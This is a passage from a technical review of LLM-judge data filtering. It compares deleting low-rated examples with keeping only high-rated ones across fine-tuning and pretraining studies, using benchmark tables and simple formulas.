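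A later test on a larger pool found a smaller benefit. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 of 300,000 examples. The model averaged 58.1 on five benchmarks when the examples were chosen by the AlpaGasus method, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. It averaged 57.4 with randomly chosen examples and 57.7 with the full set.

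### Deleting the worst: CLEAR

Chen and Mueller (2024), in *Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning*, proposed the opposite strategy, deleting an example only if the judge is confident that it is bad. Their method, CLEAR, uses the model about to be fine-tuned as the judge. The model writes several answers to each prompt and states how confident it is that the dataset's answer is good. CLEAR combines this stated confidence with a measure of how well the model's answers agree with the dataset's.

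To test this, they corrupted 20% of the training answers in three datasets, either by swapping answers between examples or by replacing them with a random sentence from the passage in the prompt. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy after fine-tuning.

| Training data | Wikipedia questions | Emails | Reading with arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with corrupted answers | 64.5% | 43.0% | 56.8% |
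| Random half | 62.9% | 43.0% | 65.2% |
| Worst half deleted, by a score from 1 to 5 | 78.4% | 39.7% | 73.0% |
| Worst half deleted, by confidence | 81.5% | 46.7% | 71.7% |

Deleting by confidence helped on all three datasets, but some of the gain can be explained by the effect of deleting half the data at random. On the arithmetic questions, random deletion raised accuracy by 8.4 points, more than half of the 14.9 points gained by deleting by confidence. The judge's contribution is clearest on the Wikipedia questions, where deleting by confidence beat random deletion by almost 19 points. With Llama 2 7B in place of GPT-3.5, filtering gained 10 points on the Wikipedia questions and 2.7 on the arithmetic questions, but lost 1 on emails.

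The experiment also filtered less cautiously than the strategy proposes, deleting every example with below-median confidence although only a fifth of the answers were corrupted. Even a judge that caught all the corrupted answers would have deleted three uncorrupted examples for every two corrupted ones. At a 50% cut-off, deleting the lowest-rated examples is the same as keeping the highest-rated ones, so CLEAR's success is no evidence for one policy over the other. The planted errors were also crude, and judges catch crude errors more easily than fluent mistakes.

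### Closer comparisons from 2026

*ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and search, compares three versions of one fine-tuning set. The first was filtered only by basic format checks and held about 2.08 million examples. The second also dropped the roughly 12% of examples that a model-based filter had marked for review or deletion. The third kept only the 1.145 million examples that passed the strictest checks.

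The most strictly filtered version had the highest average over six benchmarks, 68.8 compared with 67.8 for the unfiltered version. But the whole gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where the score rose from 58.5 to 68.6. The average over the other five benchmarks fell from 69.6 to 68.9, and one programming score dropped from 73.8 to 67.6. On an instruction-following test, the unfiltered version scored 72.6, the lightly filtered one 71.2 and the strictly filtered one 71.9. The policy that looks best therefore depends on the skill tested, and without randomly chosen sets of the same size for comparison, it is hard to separate the effect of the filter from that of dataset size.

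In *Quality, Not Just Outcome*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a coding model on training sets of the same size, 1,024 records each. Each record showed another model repairing software and ended in a fix that passed its tests. Most of the sets came from a formula that scores a record's structure, for example whether the model kept repeating a failed command, but GPT-4o chose one set. They tested the fine-tuned models on SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems.

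| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 24.4% |
| Lowest-scored records | 21.8% |
| Random records | 24.8% |
| Records with the fewest plain faults | 25.2% |
| Highest-scored records | 27.6% |
| GPT-4o's choice | 28.4% |

Training on the lowest-scored records gave results 3.0 points worse than training on random ones, and training on the highest-scored gave results 2.8 points better, so the formula was about equally informative at both ends. Selecting records without plain faults, the policy closest to deleting bad examples, gained only 0.4 points over random selection. That is unsurprising, since only 14% of the random records had such a fault. The fixed training-set size also removed deletion's main advantage, which is that it keeps more data. Deleting only the faulty records would have left roughly 33,000 of the 38,382 eligible records, but the team didn't train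 on that set.

Each score comes from a single training run, and with 500 problems its standard error is about 2 points. One variant of the formula that left out a component with a quarter of the weight selected records that did worse than random ones (23.0%). Either that component is essential or the scores are noisy.

A third study, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), found no benefit from selection. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples by structure and predicted that the top quarter would beat a random quarter by more than 2 points. Training on the top quarter gave a score of 69.5, compared with 69.0 for the random quarter and 69.5 for the full set. This controlled comparison did not reproduce an earlier pattern in the study, where smaller sets seemed to do better but came from different collections.

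The table lists the sets that each of these experiments included. None has all of them.

| Study | Full data | Worst deleted | Best kept | Random set of equal size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (AlpaGasus) | yes | lowest 25% | top 18% | only for the top 18% |
| Chen and Mueller (CLEAR) | yes | lowest 50% | same set | yes |
| *ZGCM-1* | yes | about 12% | top 55% | no |
| Li and colleagues (coding records) | no | only at equal size | top 1,024 | yes |
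| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* | yes | no | top 25% | yes |

### How much is the extra data worth?

Deleting low-rated examples keeps more data than selecting only the highest-rated ones, but the extra data often doesn't improve the model. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) tested five ways of choosing examples by difficulty and found that performance levelled off by the time the model had seen half the data. Random choice was competitive throughout and often the best method. In the experiment by Pang and colleagues, training on a random thirtieth of the data worked almost as well as training on all of it.

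Other studies find that small training sets must be well chosen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2026), models trained on a random 5% to 15% of the data often did worse than models trained on all of it. When the same share was chosen by a measure of each example's effect on training, the models often matched or beat those trained on the full data. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that training on a selected 10% of the data beat training on all of it in nearly every evaluation. Neither method relies on a judge's ratings of quality.

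A simple calculation shows why the amount of data matters. Suppose a fine-tuned model falls short of its best possible score by 100/√n + 20b points, where n is the number of training examples and b is the share that are bad. Suppose also that a tenth of the original data is bad. With the judge from the earlier 10,000-item example, deletion keeps 84% of the data, and 3.6% of what it keeps is bad. Selection keeps the highest-rated tenth, of which 1% is bad.

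| Examples available | Shortfall with full data | Flagged examples deleted | Best tenth kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Deletion works better when data is scarce, because losing nine tenths of the data does more harm than the remaining errors. As the dataset grows, that loss matters less and strict selection becomes the better choice, provided the judge's top tenth is cleaner than what deletion leaves. A judge that is weak at the top of its ranking could remove this advantage. If 3.6% of the top tenth were also bad, deletion would work better at every size.

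### Adding data in order of rating

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how the rating cut-off affects fine-tuning. Llama 3 8B wrote answers to mathematics and science questions. A small classifier used the internal activity of Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, to pass or fail each answer on five qualities, giving it a score from 0 to 5. The team fine-tuned an older model, Llama 2 7B, on the top-rated 10% of answers, then the top 20%, and so on up to the full set. They repeated this with ratings from DeepSeek-V3, a large model, and with answers in random order.

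Ordering examples by either set of ratings generally beat random order, and the cheap classifier did about as well as DeepSeek-V3. As the training set grew, performance rose, fell and then rose again. Li and colleagues explain that the best answers help at first, weaker ones then lower the average quality, and the amount of data eventually makes up for it. They conclude that quality matters most when data is scarce and that quantity may matter more as data grows.

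The curve supports keeping the highest-rated examples when only a small part of the data can be used for training. If all of it can be used, deleting the lowest-rated tenth would lose the gain at the end of the curve. Extra volume alone can't explain that gain if the last answers added are harmful, so the model must have learned something from some of them, perhaps because low-rated answers tend to come from hard questions that it needed to practise. In the invented formula above, every bad example is harmful, which rules out this possibility. That is why the formula favours selection when data is plentiful and the curve does not.

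However, the curve is weak evidence about any particular cut-off. The total has only six possible values, so many answers tie, and which ones fall in the lowest tenth is partly arbitrary. Random order also did better at some points in the middle of the range, where the dip occurs.

### What do the lowest-rated examples teach?

In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation*, Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues (2025) trained models that handle both images and text directly on the rejected examples. They had GPT-4o examine questions that a smaller model, LLaVA, had answered wrongly and write new questions to practise the same skills. GPT-4o then rated each new example as incorrect (1), partly correct (2) or correct (3), and the filter kept only those rated 3. For the two benchmarks below, this removed only about 29% of the examples, so in practice it deleted the worst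 rather than selecting the best.

On OK-VQA, whose questions about pictures require outside knowledge, the model scored 63.3 with the filter and 58.8 without it. The filter made less difference on ScienceQA, where the scores were 73.0 and 72.2. Adding only the examples with the lowest rating gave a score of 57.5 on OK-VQA. The paper's main results give 61.5 instead of 63.3 for the filtered OK-VQA data, which would reduce the benefit of filtering there from 4.5 points to 2.7.

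The model scored 57.0 on OK-VQA without any of the new examples, so the lowest-rated ones did no net harm by themselves. They apparently did harm when mixed with good examples. Training on 9,009 filtered examples raised the score to 61.3, while training on the largest unfiltered set raised it to only 58.8, even though that set presumably contained many more good examples. These differences may partly be noise. Adding 9,009 real examples from the benchmark's own training set lowered the score to 54.3, which is hard to explain by the quality of the examples.

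### Correcting the ratings first

Pang and colleagues tried to repair a judge's ratings before using them. Their method, DS², works as follows:

1. A judge rates every example from 0 to 5.
2. The method estimates how often the judge gives score j to an example that deserves score i. It needs no human labels, because it assumes that examples with very similar content deserve the same score and treats disagreement between their ratings as error.
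3. It finds the ratings that conflict most with those of similar examples and replaces as many as the estimate implies are wrong.
4. It sorts the examples by corrected score, then by how much they differ from the rest, and keeps the top 10,000 of 300,000.

The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's average score on five benchmarks after fine-tuning. The model scored 57.4 when trained on randomly chosen examples and 57.7 when trained on the full dataset.

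| Judge | Highest ratings only | With a preference for unusual examples | With corrected ratings too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.1 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 58.1 | 60.2 | 61.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 61.1 |

Correction added 0.4 to 1.2 points, but preferring unusual examples added more for every judge. Strict selection may therefore lose as much from repetitive examples as from wrong ratings. Similarly, in *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), training sets with half top-scored and half random examples did better than sets with only top-scored examples in three of five set-ups.

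Assuming that similar examples deserve similar ratings is risky when the main fault is a factual error. In the Canadian example, answer C is worded much like A and B, so the correction might raise its low rating to match theirs. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that small differences in wording can break the assumption, but argue that this matters less for their ratings, which also cover qualities such as rarity and informativeness.

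### Using weak answers to find bad prompts

A bad example may have a bad prompt instead of a bad answer. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) looked for such prompts in data for preference training, which trains a model to favour the better of two answers to each prompt. Llama 3.1 8B wrote 64 answers to each prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers formed the pair. The researchers assumed that an unclear prompt produces answers that vary widely in quality, including some very poor ones. Their method, Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), therefore keeps a prompt only if the worse answer's score and length are both above the medians for worse answers and the score gap between the two answers is below the median gap.

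The team compared RIP with a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, which judged the prompts directly.

| Filter | Prompts kept | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 48.4 | 37.9 | 41.5 |
| Judge rates prompts from 0 to 5 | 15,963 | 47.4 | 40.7 | 45.2 |
| Judge marks prompts useful or not | 4,299 | 45.5 | 42.0 | 43.3 |
| RIP | 4,538 | 57.8 | 43.1 | 45.6 |

The middle rows happen to compare the two policies with one judge, although the judge used a different scale for each. Deleting the worst fifth of the prompts did better than keeping the best fifth on two of the three tests, by about 2 points each, but it did worse on the third. RIP beat both policies, and it also beat unfiltered sets at every size the team tried.

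RIP appears to delete many acceptable prompts along with the bad ones. It reduced the share of low-quality prompts from 22.9% to 8.9%, as judged by two strong models. If those shares apply to all 20,000 prompts, RIP removed about 91% of the low-quality ones and 73% of the acceptable ones. That makes it a very imprecise detector of bad prompts, and some of its benefit probably comes from which acceptable prompts it keeps. Pairs whose worse answer is still decent and scores close to the better one may be more useful for training on pairs, so the result may not carry over to fine-tuning on single answers.

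### Rewriting low-rated examples

Yang and colleagues tried to recover useful content from low-rated examples that would otherwise be deleted. GPT-4o-mini rated the 300,932 examples from 0 to 5, and the team corrected the ratings with the method from DS². They grouped similar examples with scores of 0 to 2, picked representatives and had GPT-4o-mini merge the content of two or more into a new question and answer. Further prompts checked whether each new example kept the key information, had a clear question with enough context, and answered it directly. If an example failed a check, the method added a specific repair instruction and tried again, up to twice. This produced 54,888 new examples. The table shows average scores on five benchmarks.

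| Training data | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All 300,932 examples | 48.7 | 56.8 |
| 131,247 high-rated (3–5) | 50.3 | 56.0 |
| 123,786 low-rated (0–2) | 45.7 | 51.8 |
| Random 54,888 of the low-rated | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Low-rated, rewritten one at a time | 46.1 | 52.7 |
| 54,888 merged examples | 52.2 | 57.4 |

Dropping every example rated below 3 raised Mistral's score by 1.6 points and lowered Llama's by 0.8, and both changes are smaller than the variation between repeated runs on the full data. The low-rated examples were clearly worse training material than the high-rated ones. But training on a random subset of fewer than half of the low-rated examples scored about 3 points higher than training on all of them, so part of the problem was the amount of training on such data.

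The merged examples did best on both models, though they only narrowly beat the full data on Llama. When the team checked 30 of them by hand, only 18 had answers faithful to their sources, and only 14 passed all five criteria. Merging also changed the mix of tasks, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so better quality may not explain the higher scores.

CLEAR's second stage replaces answers more selectively. After filtering, the fine-tuned model writes a new answer to each prompt, and the original model compares it with the one in the dataset. The new answer replaces the old one only if the original model is at least 80% confident that it is better. Training GPT-3.5 again on the corrected data raised its accuracy on emails from 46.7% to 56.3%, but added about a point or less on the other two datasets. When GPT-3.5 wrote the replacements without being fine-tuned first, accuracy on emails fell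 to 6%, even though every replacement had passed the same confidence check.

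## Does filtering web text for pretraining work by removing noise or by finding the best?

Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web. A judge can read every example in most fine-tuning sets, but pretraining sets are too large for that. *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that having Google's Gemini Flash rate all of FineWeb-Edu, a widely used collection of educational web pages, would cost about $46 million. FineWeb-Edu was already filtered from a much larger collection.

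Developers therefore have a judge rate a sample, and train a much smaller model to imitate it. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used FineWeb-Edu's recipe on German web text:

1. Llama 3.3 70B rated the educational quality of 500,000 randomly chosen documents.
2. A small model learned to predict these ratings from the text.
3. The small model rated the documents in the collection.
4. The researchers deleted every document that scored below 3.

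The judge read up to 4,096 tokens of each document, but the small model read at most 1,024, so the small model couldn't detect a fault that appeared late in a long page.

The cut-off matters as much as the ratings. On FineWeb-Edu's scale from 0 to 5, a cut-off of 3 keeps only the best 8% or so of general web text, and even a cut-off of 2 keeps only about 36%, according to *Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026). *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) used a cut-off of 2 on Arabic text, and the resulting model was more accurate over ten benchmarks than one trained on a larger set from a different kind of filter. *LittleLearner* filtered strictly, aiming for a model that knows only what American children learn up to fifth grade. On two test collections, its filter removed nearly all the text above that level but kept only 35% to 42% of the suitable text. In this report's terms, it had almost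 perfect recall on bad items and a false-alarm rate of about 60%.

A small classifier trained on a judge's ratings copies the judge's mistakes and adds its own. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained only on English text and did not work well on Portuguese, so *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) used a judge's ratings of 120,000 Portuguese documents to train a new one. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) did the same for Hindi with 320,000 documents.

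### Classifiers that learn from trusted text

An older kind of filter uses a classifier instead of a language-model judge. Developers choose a small collection of text they trust, such as Wikipedia, and train the classifier to distinguish it from ordinary web text. The classifier scores each web document by how likely it is to belong to the trusted collection, and the developers keep the highest-scoring share. The usual explanation is that this helps by finding web pages that resemble the trusted text.

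Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. They filtered a 32-trillion-token web collection using five different choices of trusted text, then trained small models (350 million parameters) on what was left. They kept enough text to train every model without repeating a document. Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but accuracy dipped at the strictest setting when the trusted text was about mathematics.

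If the filter worked by finding text like the trusted collection, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that collection. For four of the five trusted collections, prediction improved only up to a point, then got worse. For two of those four, models trained on the most strictly filtered text predicted the trusted collection less well than a model trained on unfiltered web text. The exception among the five was ARC-Easy, which served as both the trusted text and the test.

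The explanation lies in how the classifier scores a document. An ideal classifier gives it the score

score = h / (h + w)

where h is how common that kind of document is in the trusted collection and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose plain explanations make up 10% of the trusted collection and 5% of the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the trusted collection and 0.1% of the web. Explanations score 0.67 and exercises score 0.91. A strict filter keeps only the exercises, although explanations are ten times as common in the trusted collection. The filter favours text that is rare on the web, and so in effect it also discards the parts of the trusted collection that look like ordinary web pages.

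To check this, the team sorted one trusted collection, KnowledgePile, into ten groups by the classifier's score. As the filter became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. The discarded part also seems to have been less useful, because fine-tuning a larger model on the top group improved its accuracy on ARC-Easy, but fine-tuning it on the whole collection did not.

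A further experiment compared the text a filter selects with the text it was trained to recognise. The team took the top-scoring 20% of the web as a new trusted collection, large enough to train a model on directly, and trained a second classifier to recognise it. A model trained on the top 1% by the second classifier's scores reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for a model trained on the new trusted collection.

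Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the main value of filtering is "removing bad data at scale, not carving out a tiny 'golden' subset". Their accuracy results don't fit that conclusion very well, because the top 1% of documents beat the top 20%, and stricter cut-offs mostly beat looser ones. "Removing noise" fairly describes how the classifier scores documents, since it favours those unlike typical web text, but that doesn't mean a lenient cut-off works better. The researchers also assumed an unlimited supply of text, which favours strict selection.

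A test that divided the web into bands by score gives better support for the advice. Models trained on the middle bands predicted the text in the top 5% better than models trained on that top 5%, and the same was true of the bottom 30%. The highest-scoring text may be too uniform to learn from efficiently, though the test measured how well models predicted text, not how accurately they answered questions.

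### Shuffled text as a comparison

Nait Saada and colleagues also made data that was certainly worse by shuffling the tokens in a share of the documents. Models trained on less shuffled mixtures usually predicted the more heavily shuffled mixtures better than models trained on those mixtures did. Models trained on entirely unshuffled text were the exception. The team proposes this comparison as a test of quality, because if training on clean data makes a model better at predicting dirty data than training on the dirty data does, there is no reason to train on the dirty data. The pattern changed little across models of 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters.

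The classifier's scores failed this test because training on higher-scoring text did not generally help with lower-scoring text. This suggests that the scores partly reflect style and subject. One classifier also learned to favor short documents, because those in its trusted collection, OpenOrca, were shorter than those on the web. This bias disappeared only when the team also trained the classifier on shorter web documents.

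None of this shows how judges behave. A small model that imitates a judge learns to predict ratings, which don't depend directly on how common a kind of document is on the web, so the argument from h and w doesn't apply to it. But the model could still learn a shortcut, such as relying on length, and the documents a judge rates highest could be too alike.

### Asking a model whether text is worth training on

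Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2024) had a judge rate the documents directly in *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*. In their method, Ask-LLM, the judge reads a passage and answers whether it contains "informative signal" for pretraining a language model. According to the prompt, an informative passage should be well formatted, contain usable knowledge of the world and have no harmful content. The score is the probability that the judge assigns to "yes".

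The team applied this to C4, a web collection of 184 billion tokens, and kept the highest-rated 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%. They trained every model on 524 billion tokens in total, which meant repeating each document about three times when using the full collection and about 14 times when using a fifth of it. The table shows how much of the gap to the next larger model size was closed by training on each fifth of the data. A negative figure means the model did worse than one trained on the full collection.

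| Training data | Model with 60 million parameters | Model with 800 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | −0.2% | −6.5% |
| Fifth that another model found most predictable | −7.8% | −32.7% |
| Fifth rated highest by Ask-LLM | 4.2% | 33.0% |

The 33% is an average over 111 tasks, and some of the individual results were weak. On MMLU, the larger model scored 40.7 with the full data and 43.6 with the highest-rated fifth, but it scored 43.3 with a random fifth, so almost none of that gain came from the judge's ratings. On a set of reasoning tests, its score fell from 21.6 with the full data to 20.0 with the highest-rated fifth. The clearest benefit was on question answering, where the score rose from 73.0 to 77.1, compared with 70.1 for the random fifth.

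This experiment comes closer than the fine-tuning studies to comparing the two policies, because it used one judge at several cut-offs and also trained on random samples. Sachdeva and colleagues recommend removing the lowest-rated text if the aim is to beat a model trained on everything, and keeping the highest-rated if only a small amount of text can be used. At roughly a quarter to a half of the data, a method that needs less compute and just picks varied documents also did well. Models trained on Ask-LLM's selection could still beat those trained on the full data when it rejected 90% of the text.

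Ask-LLM's main practical limit is cost, since it needs a judge call for every document. Sachdeva and colleagues argue that developers can spread this cost over many training runs. The models they trained were also very small by current standards. C4 had already been through several rule-based filters, so the judge had less obviously bad text to remove than it would in raw web text.

*TBDFiltering* (2026) gives newer evidence that judge ratings help. Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion tokens chosen with such ratings did better on eight tasks than models trained on randomly chosen text. The paper could not establish whether its method also beats the FineWeb-Edu recipe, because the two used different judges.

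### Comparing documents in pairs

Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, had GPT-3.5 compare documents instead of scoring them. In a small test with ten documents, its comparisons agreed better with the team's own ranking than its scores did (a Kendall's tau of 0.79 against 0.61). The method has four steps:

1. GPT-3.5 compares 250,000 pairs of short extracts on each of four qualities: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. It sees each pair in both orders.
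2. A model with 1.3 billion parameters learns to give each text a rating s, such that the chance of B beating A rises with s(B) − s(A).
3. This model rates a collection of 260 billion tokens.
4. The team draws 30 billion tokens, choosing each document with a probability proportional to exp(s/τ).

The temperature τ controls how strict the selection is. At τ = 0, only the highest-rated documents are selected. At τ = 2, a document rated one standard deviation above average is about 1.6 times as likely to be selected as an average one, and a document one standard deviation below is about 0.6 times as likely.

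The comparisons cost $2,820, and rating the whole collection took 520 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Wettig and colleagues then trained a new 1.3-billion-parameter model on each selection. The table gives each model's average accuracy on ten tasks.

| Quality rated | Highest-rated only | Higher-rated more likely (τ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Educational value | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Facts and trivia | 45.8 | 46.2 |
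| Expertise needed | 43.9 | 46.0 |
| Writing style | 43.4 | 45.0 |

Random selection scored 44.9, and keeping only the highest-rated text did worse than this on two of the four qualities. The softer rule never did worse than random selection, though the difference for writing style was negligible. Using the softer rule to select for educational value improved results on all ten tasks and nearly matched a model trained on 50% more random text (46.8).

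Strict selection made the models worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity, the usual measure of this, is better when lower. It was 8.96 after training on randomly selected text, 10.59 after training only on the text with the highest educational ratings, and 11.23 after training only on the text with the lowest. Both extremes are poor samples of the language as a whole. The softer rule gave a perplexity of 8.91.

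Wettig and colleagues didn't try deleting the lowest-rated tenth and sampling at random from the rest. The softer rule is a compromise between the two policies, since it makes low-rated text rarer without excluding it. Keeping some of that text may be useful, because selecting text rated low for facts or required expertise improved scores on all three common-sense tests, even though selecting low-rated text brought no meaningful gain overall.

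### Whose text the ratings remove

A judge sometimes marks down text that is not bad. The prompt told GPT-3.5 to ignore a text's language, but the ratings still favoured English over other languages on Wikipedia. Some pages that were merely about schools and universities also received high ratings for educational value.

To look for social bias, Wettig and colleagues applied the softer rule to 10 million web pages whose authors describe themselves. The rule kept 10% of the pages overall. When it favoured text that requires expertise, it kept 22% of pages by self-described postdoctoral fellows but only 6% of pages by people who call themselves "mommy". When it favoured educational value, it kept 6% of pages by bands. Regional differences were smaller, although ratings for writing style mildly favoured Europe. Keeping only the highest-rated pages made the imbalances far larger, which is another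 argument against strict selection.

Some of these imbalances follow from the qualities being rated, because research pages do require more expertise than most personal pages. Wettig and colleagues did not measure how the imbalances affect the trained models. They also warn that their results may not hold for larger models, and that properly checking the ratings would require many more human judgements.

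### Does a large enough model need a filter?

All these results come from models with limited training. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) studied filtering when computing power is not the constraint. They trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, often repeating the same text many times. They compared the unfiltered text with five filtered versions. The mildest filter, which only required a few common English words, kept 50% of the tokens. The strictest, DCLM-Baseline, which includes a classifier trained on trusted text, kept 2%.

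The smallest model did worse when trained on the unfiltered text than on four of the filtered versions, and more training seemed unlikely ever to close the gap. But on the 670-million-token sample, models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best when trained on the unfiltered text. The models were tested on how well they predicted three clean collections, one of them FineWeb-Edu, so unfiltered training text gave these larger models better results even on the kind of text that filters are meant to select. The strictest filter left very little to train on, but giving it roughly ten times as much text did not change the result.

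Larger collections need far more training before the filter stops helping. With a collection of 670 million tokens, a billion-parameter model needed about one pass over the unfiltered text to do better than with a common rule-based filter. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues project that for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on the unfiltered text would give better results at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs so far, and the projection extrapolates to a collection 24,000 times as large as any they tested. They expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited.

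Fang et al., in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, found that up to ten passes over strictly filtered text can beat one pass over a collection ten times as large. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result above, because a model needs more than one pass to get the full benefit of unfiltered text.

Mohri and colleagues also deliberately added junk text to the training data. Strings of random letters did little harm to large models. Adding web documents with their words shuffled eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as normal text. Even then, the model was still improving when training stopped. A shuffled page about France still puts "Paris" near "France", so the model can learn from it.

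In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada and colleagues replaced normal documents with shuffled ones, and the shuffled text was plainly worse. Mohri and colleagues instead added shuffled documents to the normal ones and trained for longer. The two results are compatible because bad text can be worse than good text and still be better than nothing. A filter therefore does harm if it deletes weak but useful text without replacing it.

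The study filtered text with simple rules and one trusted-text classifier, not a language-model judge. It covered only pretraining, on web pages from before 2023, which contain little AI-written text.

### False text that looks like good text

Mohri and colleagues expect one kind of bad text to harm models of any size. A model that reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" often enough will learn the wrong capital, because nothing marks the sentence as rubbish. They analyse this with a simplified model, in which a language model gives each answer as often as that answer appears in relevant documents. If a share p of those documents is correct, then after filtering the model gives the right answer with probability

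p / (p + (1 − p) × (1 − r) / (1 − f))

Here r and f are again recall on bad items and the false-alarm rate, so this is the share of the remaining documents that are correct. If 90% of the documents are correct before filtering, the judge from the earlier 10,000-item example raises the model's accuracy to 96%. If the false documents are so fluent that the judge catches only 10% of them, and it also wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones, accuracy stays at 90% and the filter only shrinks the dataset.

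Such text appears to be rare, at least on textbook subjects. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects and had GPT-5-mini check whether each one supported or contradicted the correct answer. In medical genetics, the worst of the four, an average of 2.8 documents per question supported the answer and 0.23 contradicted it. But GPT-5-mini was given the correct answer. A filter would have to find the false documents without one, and the judges that Krumdick and colleagues tested did worst under that condition.
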